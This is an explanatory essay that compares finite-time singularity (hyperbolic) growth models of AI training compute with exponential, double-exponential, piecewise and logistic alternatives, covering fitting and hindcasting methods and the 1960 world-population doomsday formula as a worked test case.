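# Testing Finite-Time Singularity Models of Compute Growth Against Slower Alternatives

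## Growth laws with and without a date of infinity

A finite-time singularity is a time at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. In the best-known example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a formula in 1960 to two thousand years of world population estimates, and the formula reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

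Formulas of the same family also appear in writing about compute, the arithmetic used to train and run AI systems. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how AI that speeds up AI research could in principle produce growth with a singularity, an idea it traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. It also describes the compute of the largest training runs as having grown exponentially over the past decade, which means by a constant factor each year. Exponential growth does not reach infinity at any finite date, and neither do some candidate growth laws that are faster than exponential. Other candidates grow more slowly and flatten out.

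### The equation and its singularity date

What separates these curves is how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. Let y be the growing quantity, dy/dt its rate of change, and k a positive constant:

dy/dt = k y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, k y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant at k, so y grows exponentially as y = y_0 e^(kt) and doubles every ln 2 / k years. If b is positive, the growth rate rises with y, and b measures the strength of that feedback.

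The solution for b above zero needs only a separation of variables, which Smith and Moore set as a student exercise. Collecting y on one side and t on the other gives y^-(1+b) dy = k dt, and integrating from the starting level y_0 gives

y^-b = y_0^-b − b k t

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at a definite time. At that moment y^-b is zero, which means that y is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the singularity date:

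t_s = y_0^-b / (b k)

*Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) has the same expression in other letters, under the name of an explosion time. Writing q for 1/b turns the solution into its more familiar form, the hyperbola

y = A / (t_s − t)^q, with A = (q/k)^q

Substituting this into k y^b gives a hyperbola's growth rate as q / (t_s − t), the exponent divided by the time left. The time left is therefore the exponent divided by the current growth rate. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an example with q = 1. Processor performance that doubles every 18 months has a continuous growth rate of 0.46 a year. If processors improving at that rate began to drive their own improvement, the singularity would follow 1/0.46, or 2.16, years later.

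A faster series gives an even nearer date. Growth by a factor of 5 a year is a continuous rate of ln 5, about 1.61. With an exponent q of 1, the singularity is seven and a half months away; with q = 10 it is six years away, and with q = 100 it is sixty-two years away. As q grows, the hyperbola flattens into an exponential, so data that look exponential can never exclude every hyperbola. They can only show that the date must be later. A singularity date is therefore not very informative without its exponent and margin of error.

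The doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left. At time t, the next doubling takes (1 − 2^(−1/q)) (t_s − t) years, so a graph of doubling time against date is a straight line that reaches zero at t_s. With q = 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time. The table shows a hyperbola with q = 1, a starting level of 1 and a singularity in year 10.

| Year | Level | Growth rate per year | Years to next doubling |
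|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 40% | 1.25 |
| 8.75 | 8 | 80% | 0.63 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% | 0.05 |

### Curves without a date

Growth is super-exponential whenever its doubling time shrinks, but the doubling time can shrink for ever without reaching zero. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. With g_0 for the growth rate at the start and c for the yearly rate at which it rises, the formula is

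y = y_0 exp[(g_0/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

Setting both g_0 and c to 0.1 gives this curve the same starting level, growth rate and initial acceleration as the hyperbola above.

| Year | Level | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 15 | 33 | 45% |
| 20 | 595 | 74% |

This double exponential is still finite in year 10, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, because the two growth rates respond differently to a doubling of y. On the hyperbola, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, so for b = 1 the growth rate also doubles. On this double exponential, each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, about 7 percentage points.

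In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a general test for whether a growth law has a singularity date. Suppose that dy/dt = f(y), where f stays positive. Growing by a small amount dy takes dy/f(y) of time, so growing from y_0 to infinity takes the integral of 1/f(y) from y_0 upwards. If that integral is finite, there is a singularity date. For f(y) = k y^(1+b) it is finite for every b above zero, so anyone who works only with power laws will conclude that all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. For f(y) = y log y, however, the integral is infinite and the solution is a double exponential. Growth under f(y) = y (log y)^2 is only slightly faster, but it has a singularity date.

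Ord warns that rising growth rates on a chart do not necessarily lead to a singularity. If growth is 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and keeps rising by the same step indefinitely, the curve has the form e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but has no singularity. He thinks this intermediate kind of growth is the more likely one in models of AI research.

Discrete time has a similar effect. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* shows that an equation with a singularity in continuous time gives double-exponential growth when time advances in fixed steps. The quantity stays finite at every date because only finitely many steps come before it, and each adds a finite amount.

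A piecewise exponential involves no feedback at all. It joins ordinary exponentials with different growth rates at a break point t_b:

y = y_0 e^(g_1 t) up to t_b, and y = y_0 e^(g_1 t_b + g_2 (t − t_b)) after it

Here the growth rate is 10% until year 5 and 30% from then on.

| Year | Level | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 10%, then 30% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 30% |
| 15 | 33 | 30% |
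| 20 | 148 | 30% |

In year 15 this curve has almost the same value as the double exponential, although its growth rate changed only once. A single event could cause that change, such as a group of rich companies deciding to buy chips. Such an event doesn't imply that the growth rate will change again, so the two curves can give different forecasts even where they fit the past equally well.

The S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at the start and then levels off below a ceiling K:

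dy/dt = r y (K − y), with the solution y = K / [1 + (K/y_0 − 1) e^(−rKt)]

With K = 100 and r = 0.001 it starts out growing at just under 10% a year.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 36 | 55 |
| 60 | 80 | 403 |
| 80 | 97 | 2,981 |

Logistic growth may not level off if its ceiling, K, also rises. Johansen and Sornette point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that the logistic equation can produce a singularity when K keeps rising ahead of y. For example, if K is always twice y, the bracket K − y equals y and the equation becomes dy/dt = r y², the hyperbola with b = 1.

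### What a singularity date can mean in a finite world

A hyperbola that describes real compute has to fail before its singularity date, because the number of chips can't be infinite. With an exponent of 1, the doubling that begins a year before the date takes six months, and the one that begins a day before takes twelve hours. No industry could double the world's stock of AI chips in twelve hours. The singularity date is therefore an upper limit on how long the curve can stay accurate, not a forecast of what will happen on that day.

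Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects growth to actually reach infinity. He compares the hyperbola to the exponential, which also breaks down eventually but is still a good model of the early part of many processes. A hyperbola might hold only briefly and still cover a very large range of levels. The formula does not describe what happens after it fails. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such growth into an S-curve well before the singularity date. Roodman, whose model sends world output to infinity, allows that output may only rise a great deal, or that growth may undermine an input it depends on and then collapse. Kendiukhov treats the singularity as a stand-in for a change of regime.

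The impossibility of infinite compute is therefore a weak objection to a hyperbolic fit. A much better objection would be that the growth rate had stopped rising along the curve q / (t_s − t) while t_s was still years away.

### Three quantities called "compute growth"

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. Installed compute is the total computing capacity of all AI chips operating at a given time, either in the world or in one cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has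 grown 5-fold a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

The units show how these fit together. Dollars, times operations per second per dollar, times seconds, gives operations:

training compute = value of the chips in the run × price-performance × training time

Strictly, utilisation is a fourth factor, because chips never run at their full rated speed. Epoch AI found that it rose only 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data, and left it out of its breakdown. In that breakdown, training time has grown 1.53-fold a year since 2018. Dividing the 5-fold annual growth in training compute by 1.53 and by 1.49 implies that the value of the chips in a run grew about 2.2-fold a year. This is a rough figure because the three rates come from different periods.

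Spending can also mean the cost of a training run, which Epoch AI estimates is rising 3.5-fold a year. That cost already includes the length of the run, since a longer run occupies the chips for longer, so multiplying by training time would count it twice. The right check is 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the measured 5.

Epoch AI splits the product differently, into the speed of each chip (1.41-fold a year), the number of chips (1.69-fold) and training time (1.53-fold). These multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measures directly over the same models. The two differ because different models lack different figures. For the models with all three, the product grows 4.27-fold.

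Installed compute limits how many chips one developer can gather. If the largest training run kept a constant share of the world's chips, a 3.3-fold increase in installed compute and a 1.53-fold increase in run length would together raise training compute about 5-fold. But the share has not been constant. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world has, and warns that once the leading laboratories hold most of the installed compute, their growth will depend much more closely on chip production.

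Because growth factors multiply, growth rates add, and one series can speed up while another slows down. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip sales, spending on AI chips rose 2.5-fold and price-performance 1.4-fold between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, so the capacity sold per quarter rose 3.6-fold. Over the following year, growth in price-performance accelerated to 1.8-fold, but spending rose only 1.6-fold, and growth in the capacity sold slowed to 2.8-fold. Whether growth appears to accelerate over those two years therefore depends on which series is plotted.

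Training time could produce a similar split. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. With all other trends unchanged, including those in chips, 5-fold growth would drop to about 3.3-fold.

The growth rate of training compute is the sum of the growth rates of spending, price-performance and training time. If that sum goes to infinity on some date, at least one of the three rates must too. Training compute can therefore grow hyperbolically only if one of these factors grows hyperbolically or faster, and each factor has its own record to check.

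### Scoring a fit

A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit the data more closely, so comparing these curves takes more than measuring closeness of fit. An exponential has two adjustable numbers (a starting level and a rate), a hyperbola has three, and a piecewise exponential with one break has four. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, includes a penalty for each one. For a least-squares fit it equals n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n, up to a constant, where n is the number of data points, RSS the sum of the squared errors and p the number of adjustable numbers. Lower is better, and between two curves with the same p, a gap of 10 means that the data are about 150 times more probable under the better one. Bootstrap resampling shows how much a result depends on a few points. The analyst draws n points at random from the data, with repeats allowed, refits every curve, and does this perhaps a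 thousand times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval, and the share of draws in which one curve beats another shows how secure the ranking is. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into ten parts, fits each curve to nine of them, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Epoch AI used all three methods in 2024 to compare exponential, piecewise and hyperbolic fits to AI training compute. None of them quite tests a prediction of a singularity date. When the ten parts are random, the curve has usually been fitted to data from both before and after the points it must predict, whereas the singularity date concerns years beyond all the data. The closest test is a hindcast, in which the analyst fits the curve to data up to some past date and scores it on what came later.

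## How soon the models' predictions separate

A hindcast can distinguish two curves only if their predictions differ by more than the noise in the data. Curves with the same level and growth rate today separate slowly, so it helps to calculate how slowly before interpreting a fit.

### One starting point, several curves

Suppose training compute is growing 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, which is a continuous growth rate g of 1.61. In an exponential model the rate stays constant, while in a hyperbolic model with an exponent q of 20 it rises, and the singularity is 12.4 years away.

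A double exponential can start with the same growth rate and acceleration as the hyperbola. The hyperbola's growth rate initially rises by g²/q a year and the double exponential's by gc, so the accelerations match if c = g/q, about 8% a year.

Let x be the share of the 12.4 years that has passed. Dividing each curve by the exponential gives

hyperbola ÷ exponential = (1 − x)^(−q) e^(−qx)

double exponential ÷ exponential = exp[q(e^x − 1 − x)]

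The table shows these ratios, along with those for a hyperbola with q = 10, whose singularity date is only 6.2 years away.

| Years from now | Double exponential (matched to q = 20) | Hyperbola, q = 20 | Hyperbola, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 49 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 4,000 |

With q = 10, the hyperbola is well above the exponential within about two years. With q = 20, the hyperbola takes three years to reach double the exponential's level. By year five, compute has grown by a factor of 3,125 under the exponential and about 29,600 under the hyperbola with q = 20.

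The double exponential is much harder than the exponential to tell apart from the hyperbola. The hyperbola is only 7% above the double exponential after three years and 1.5 times as high after five. In a power series in t, the logarithm of the hyperbola's ratio to the exponential starts with g²t²/(2q), while the logarithm of its ratio to the double exponential starts with g³t³/(6q²), which is far smaller in the early years. A forecaster who finds compute at twice the exponential's level in year three can therefore tell that growth sped up, but learns almost nothing about whether the curve has a singularity date.

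A piecewise exponential matches the hyperbola nearly as well over a short period. If the growth rate jumps today from 5-fold to 6.3-fold a year and then stays constant, compute meets the hyperbola in year three and before then is never more than about 21% above it. An analyst free to choose the break date could bring the two even closer.

### How noise delays the answer

The training compute of individual AI models scatters widely around any smooth curve. Epoch AI's 2024 study fitted an exponential to frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. The fit typically missed by a factor of five or more, assuming its squared errors are in base-10 logarithms of compute. A single model at twice the predicted level is therefore no evidence of acceleration. Detecting a twofold gap would require averaging at least two dozen models, even if the forecast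 were exactly right.

Averaging over models can't remove shocks to the trend itself. If a chip shortage holds back all of one year's models, later models start from a lower level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast forecast errors grow when shocks accumulate like this. They used the unit costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant plus a random shock with standard deviation K.

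Their forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends the line τ years ahead. The forecast error has two sources. New shocks arrive in each of the τ years, and their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and that mistake is multiplied by τ, so it adds K²τ²/m. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years, which adds a correction factor. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

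Ξ(τ) = [(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m), for m above 3

A longer record shrinks the second term and the correction factor but does not change the first term. Even with an infinitely long record, the typical error grows as the square root of τ.

In the example, suppose that compute has grown steadily at 5-fold a year for ten years and moves onto the q = 20 hyperbola today. The analyst fits an exponential to those ten years and waits until compute is two typical errors above the forecast, which is close to the usual 95% threshold. The wait depends on K.

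Farmer and Lafond found that K rises with the speed of improvement. K was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, whose costs fell at continuous rates of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.84 a year respectively. Their two fitted lines, extended to a rate of 1.61, give K of about 0.7 and 1.2. That rate is far outside their data, and training compute isn't a unit cost, so the right value could well be lower, and the table covers a range of K.

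| K | Typical one-year shock | Years to tell the hyperbola from the exponential | Years to tell it from the double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | factor of 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | factor of 1.35 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | factor of 2 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 1.2 | factor of 3.3 | 9.0 | 10.8 |

With K = 0.3, the example needs ten years of past data and 4.5 years of new data to show that growth is no longer exponential. For the q = 10 hyperbola, 2.6 years of new data are enough. Halving the past record to five years would lengthen the 4.5-year wait only to 5.5 years, and doubling it to twenty would shorten the wait only to 4.1.

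The last column is optimistic because it uses the error formula for an exponential, and a double exponential has one more parameter to estimate. Even so, with K = 0.3 it takes eight years to distinguish the hyperbola from the double exponential. By then, compute on the hyperbola would have grown by a factor of about 900 million and would be growing 92-fold a year. It is hard to imagine chip supply keeping up. Both models would probably fail before then, so waiting may never show which one is better.

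The formula also assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in practice the shocks are correlated. Farmer and Lafond found that actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. Letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change made the predicted errors match the actual ones. This adjustment raises the 4.5 years in the table to 5.2.

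All of this assumes that the acceleration starts now. If growth had been hyperbolic all along, it would have been slower in the past. With q = 20 and 5-fold annual growth today, compute would have been growing 3.2-fold a year five years ago and 2.4-fold ten years ago. The simplest test is to split the record in half and compare the average growth rates. The difference would reach two standard errors with a record of about eleven years if K = 0.3, but about thirty-five years if K = 0.7, which is longer than the modern practice of training large neural networks has existed.

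Abrupt changes are much easier to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a simulation in which the rate of improvement in AI capabilities suddenly doubles. A fit with one break point to frontier models' simulated benchmark scores detected the change about three months after it began. The study concerns capabilities, not compute, and the simulated change is far sharper than anything in this example, where the hyperbola's growth rate takes 6.2 years to double. Its method would still carry over well, including the use of simulated data with no acceleration to measure how often the test raises a false alarm.

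Splitting a record into short periods can hide a gradual acceleration. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, fitted an exponential and a curve with a singularity date to carbon dioxide levels from 1850 to 1954, and again from 1959 to 2009. The two curves fitted about equally well within each period, so neither period alone gave grounds for rejecting the exponential. But the fitted exponential's growth rate rose from 0.66% a year in the earlier period to 1.6% in the later one. Part of that difference may come from the change in measurement, since the earlier data came from ice cores and the later data from air samples.

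### Plots that reveal the shape

A chart of compute against time, even on a logarithmic scale, shows the differences between these curves poorly, and other plots show them better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted four growth curves to each of several hardware records. The curves were tightly clustered over the years with data, but their extrapolations diverged widely.

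The first test is a plot of the growth rate against the level, with both on logarithmic scales. A hyperbola's growth rate is k y^b, so its plot is a straight line with slope b = 1/q. An exponential gives a flat line, and a piecewise exponential gives flat stretches with a step between them. A double exponential's growth rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the level, so its curve keeps rising but gets less steep. An S-curve's growth rate falls towards zero as the level nears its ceiling.

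With q = 20, the slope is only 0.05. A tenfold increase in compute then raises the growth rate by 12%, which a few noisy years could easily hide. If an analyst overestimates compute in one year, the estimated growth leading up to that year is also too high, so plotting growth against the level at the end of each interval tends to produce an upward slope from measurement error alone. Plotting growth against the average of the logarithms of compute at the two ends of the interval avoids this, at least if errors are equally large throughout.

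The plot of doubling time against date is easier to read. In the example, the exponential doubles every 157 days. The hyperbola's next doubling takes 155 days today and 92 days in five years, along a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date. The double exponential's also takes 155 days today, but 104 days in five years, along a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. The plot therefore distinguishes the hyperbola from the double exponential by whether the points bend. If an analyst assumes a straight line and the doubling times have been falling, that assumption produces a singularity date whatever the true curve is, because a falling line always reaches zero.

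A more formal method is to profile the likelihood, which means asking how well the best hyperbola fits for each possible singularity date in turn. For a fixed t_s, the hyperbola becomes

ln y = ln A − q ln(t_s − t)

This is an ordinary straight-line regression of ln y on ln(t_s − t), so A and q are easy to find. The analyst records the sum of squared errors, F(t_s), moves t_s along by a month or a year, and repeats. With n data points, the likelihood of each date relative to the best one is

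R(t_s) = [F(t_s) / F_min]^(−n/2)

The dates with R above 0.05 form an interval of plausible singularity dates. With 40 data points, that interval includes every date whose squared error is within 16% of the minimum.

*Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) develops the method for stock market bubbles, using a more complicated curve that combines a singularity date with oscillations. Its Shanghai example shows why a single best-fitting date can mislead. In a fit to prices up to 12 June 2015, the day the market peaked, the best-fitting date for the end of the bubble was in early July, but 18 June fitted almost as well, with a relative likelihood of 0.64. Ordinary least squares would have given only the July date.

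For compute, the upper end of the interval for t_s is likely to be poorly constrained. The data constrain today's growth rate, q / (t_s − t), much better than they constrain q or t_s separately, so moving t_s later while raising q in proportion changes the fit very little. In the limit, the hyperbola becomes an exponential. If R is still above 0.05 in that limit, the interval has no upper end and the data are compatible with no singularity.

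Even this interval can be too narrow. As Filimonov and colleagues explain, the simple profile treats the other parameters as if they were known exactly at each date, so it can overstate how much the data reveal about t_s. Their modified version adds a penalty for estimating those parameters. The interval is also too narrow if it ignores correlation between errors, because 40 data points with shared shocks contain less information than 40 independent ones. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this in their 2011 fits by assuming that the correlation between two errors decreases with the time between them.

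### Hindcasting and the 2013 comparison

Repeating a hindcast from many cut-off dates shows how the error grows as a model forecasts further ahead. Hindcasts don't automatically favor curves with extra parameters, because fitting noise in the past data usually makes a forecast worse.

The largest comparison of this kind before Farmer and Lafond's was by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected annual unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data each, and tested six formulas for how costs fall:

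| Formula | What the logarithm of cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | time |
| Wright | the logarithm of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | the logarithm of cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | the logarithm of annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | the logarithms of annual and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | time and the logarithm of cumulative production |

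For every technology and every possible cut-off year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and recorded the forecast error, which is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. They dropped the Nordhaus formula from the ranking because it fitted past data well but its forecast errors were large and erratic, which they took as a sign of overfitting. The remaining five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors.

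Wright's formula was the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. For all five formulas, the square root of the error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. Wright's and Moore's formulas nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and under exponential growth Wright's formula, like Moore's, has cost falling exponentially with time. Using Farmer and Lafond's error measure, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds that the two formulas missed in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases.

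None of the six formulas was a hyperbola in time, a double exponential or a piecewise exponential, although the 2011 paper by Nagy and colleagues had compared these curves and mentioned that tests on unseen data were under way for a wide range of technologies. Wright's formula is a power law in cumulative production, not time, so cost would reach zero on a particular date only if production became infinite on that date. The 2013 result is therefore good evidence that simple exponentials forecast unit costs tolerably well for a decade or two, but it is not evidence against a hyperbola, except for the general warning that the Nordhaus formula provides about curves with an extra parameter.

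Adding a hyperbola to such a test creates a problem that the six formulas did not have, because a hyperbola fitted to data up to an early cut-off may have a singularity date before the year it has to predict. Its forecast for that year, and therefore its error, is then infinite or undefined. Excluding these cases would hide the hyperbola's worst failures, but a single one would outweigh all the other forecasts if included in the average error. A reasonable compromise is to count these cases as failures and report their number alongside the average error of the remaining forecasts.

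There is also much less data for compute than for 62 technologies. An annual series of the largest training run from 2010 to 2026 has 17 values. Fitting to five yearly changes at a time yields 66 forecasts, but only eleven years remain after the first fit, enough for two five-year forecasts that don't overlap. The errors in the other forecasts come largely from the same unexpected changes. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this overlap by simulating thousands of artificial histories, running the hindcast on each one, and checking whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. The same procedure would work for one series, although the range would be wide.

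### Choices to make before looking at the result

An analyst who tries several series, start dates and scoring methods can probably find a combination that favours any of these curves, so analysts should settle these choices before comparing the curves.

The first step is to choose a data series, because growth rates differ between them. Epoch AI found that training compute grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024 for all notable language models, but about 5-fold a year since 2020 for the ten largest at any given time. The test also needs a rule for outliers. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used most of their training compute to simulate games, lowers Epoch AI's estimate of frontier growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

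The start date matters just as much, since a series that begins during a slow period will show acceleration and one that begins during a boom may show deceleration. The 2011 paper by Nagy and colleagues repeats a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people who select segments after the fact can tell any story they like. A good start date is chosen for a reason that doesn't depend on the growth curve, such as being the first year with reliable records. Failing that, the analyst can report the result for every start date in a range, which would show whether the preferred curve changes when the series starts, say, two years later.

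All the curves should also be fitted on the same error scale, because errors measured on different scales can't be compared. The logarithmic scale is usually better for data that span many powers of ten. On that scale, being wrong by a factor of two counts equally in every year. On a raw scale, with compute growing 5-fold a year, a 10% miss on the latest value counts as much as a 50% miss on the value from the year before and a 250% miss on the one before that, so the fit depends mostly on the last few points. The forecasts should also start from the same point. Farmer and Lafond extended the trend from the last observed value, which was on average more accurate than extending a fitted line, especially over short horizons.

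The last step is to set the decision rule, which specifies the forecast horizon, the threshold, and what each outcome will count as evidence for. In the worked example, an analyst might decide today to check compute in five years. The exponential predicts a 3,125-fold increase and the q = 20 hyperbola a 29,600-fold increase, so the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about 9,600-fold. If K is 0.3 and the yearly shocks are independent, using that threshold to choose between the two curves would give the wrong answer about one time in ten. But the matched double exponential predicts a 20,000-fold increase, which is also above the threshold, so a high result should count as evidence of acceleration and not of a singularity date. Using a second threshold halfway between the double exponential and the hyperbola, at about 24,400-fold, would give the wrong answer about four times in ten.

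## World population and world output

The oldest forecasts with a singularity date are for world population and economic output. Neither quantity is a measure of compute or a proxy for it. These forecasts come first because they can be compared with the longest records of later data. For the population formula, which predicts a singularity in November 2026, that record covers more than sixty years.

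### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded any that looked like copies of another estimate and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and that assumption leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they communicate. If a large population cooperates well enough, they argued, it resembles a single player in a game against nature, so its growth rate could rise with its size. They made the growth rate proportional to a power of population, which gives a hyperbola, and estimated the three constants by least squares:

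N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the world's population and t is the calendar year. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) give the same constants in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*. The singularity date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, and the formula typically missed the historical estimates by 7%. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that naming a day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

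The 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the year of the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its own extrapolation extended the two-thousand-year record by only 4%, but a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times in that last stretch before the singularity.

The forecast was also conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. It was meant to encourage people to prevent that growth, and it came with a calculation that cutting the birth rate to about half would hold the population steady. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer, but clearly not in the way the forecast assumed. Later data therefore can't show whether the formula would have held under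 the old birth rates, but they do show how long a hyperbola can appear to fit after the underlying growth has changed.

### Levels and growth rates since 1960

The table compares the formula with the UN's population estimates, both in billions.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −7% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | −11% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | −11% |
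| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.17 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | +55% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | +237% |

The formula's population estimates were too low for thirty years, but in 1990 the error was only 6%, less than its typical error on the data used to fit it. By 2020 its estimate was more than three times too high. At the start of 2026 it gave 205 billion, while Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reports the UN's current estimate as about 8.3 billion. The margin of error on the singularity date doesn't explain the overestimate. Moving the date 5.5 years later and keeping the other constants fixed still gives about 15 billion for 2020.

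The growth rates look quite different. These are averages over each decade, calculated from the same two columns.

| Decade | Formula, per year | Actual, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000s | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010s | 8.9% | 1.2% |

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. On a hyperbola the growth rate can only rise, so population stopped following one around 1970. Yet the hyperbolic formula predicted the size of the population more accurately for 1990 than for 1970.

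This happened because the gap between actual and predicted population accumulates from yearly differences in their growth rates. Each year, the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted population changes by the actual growth rate minus the predicted one. In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted and built up a lead over the curve. In the 1980s, it grew more slowly than predicted, which narrowed the gap until the lead was gone.

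World population fell below the formula's prediction in about 1994. IBTimes UK dates the change to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The two accounts hardly conflict, because the actual and predicted populations were then within a percent or two of each other.

In the meantime, the formula looked impressive to anyone who checked only population levels. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues cite two notes in *Science*, *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's *World population: still ahead of schedule* (1987). In 1987 population was about 8% above the formula's prediction, but its growth rate had been falling for nearly twenty years.

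Population growth averaged 1.8% a year in the 1980s, while the formula required 2.4%, so a comparison of growth rates would have revealed the discrepancy by 1990. Population is an easy case because its growth rate changes slowly and a ten-year average contains little noise. In a noisier series, the growth rate would still turn before the level did, but an analyst would need longer to be sure.

Since the 1990s, population growth has been close to linear. UN figures in Dotyk's *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026* imply that world population reached six billion in 1998 and seven billion in 2010. It reached eight billion in 2022, so each additional billion took twelve years. Under the 1960 formula, the first increase would take four and a half years and the second a little over three.

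### Refits and their dates

The hyperbola's failure after 1970 does not settle whether population ever followed one or the 1960 fit was a coincidence. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues tested this using growth rates from 206 population figures since 10,000 BCE. They plotted the reciprocal of the growth rate against time, which is similar to the doubling-time plot. From the late eighteenth century to about 1966, the points lie close to a falling straight line, as hyperbolic growth predicts, and that line reaches zero in about 2026. After 1966 they lie on a rising line, so the growth rate falls every year and the trend no longer leads to infinite population at a future date.

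That is good evidence for a hyperbolic stretch, although the plot probably makes it look neater than it was. The 206 figures are not independent estimates, because the authors combined several sources, rejected values they considered gross errors and smoothed the rest. Smoothing removes the kind of scatter that would make a straight line doubtful. The plot also shows several earlier periods of roughly constant growth rate, including the centuries from 1100 to 1680. A single hyperbola from the time of Christ to 1958 therefore describes the growth rate poorly, even though it fits the levels to within 7%.

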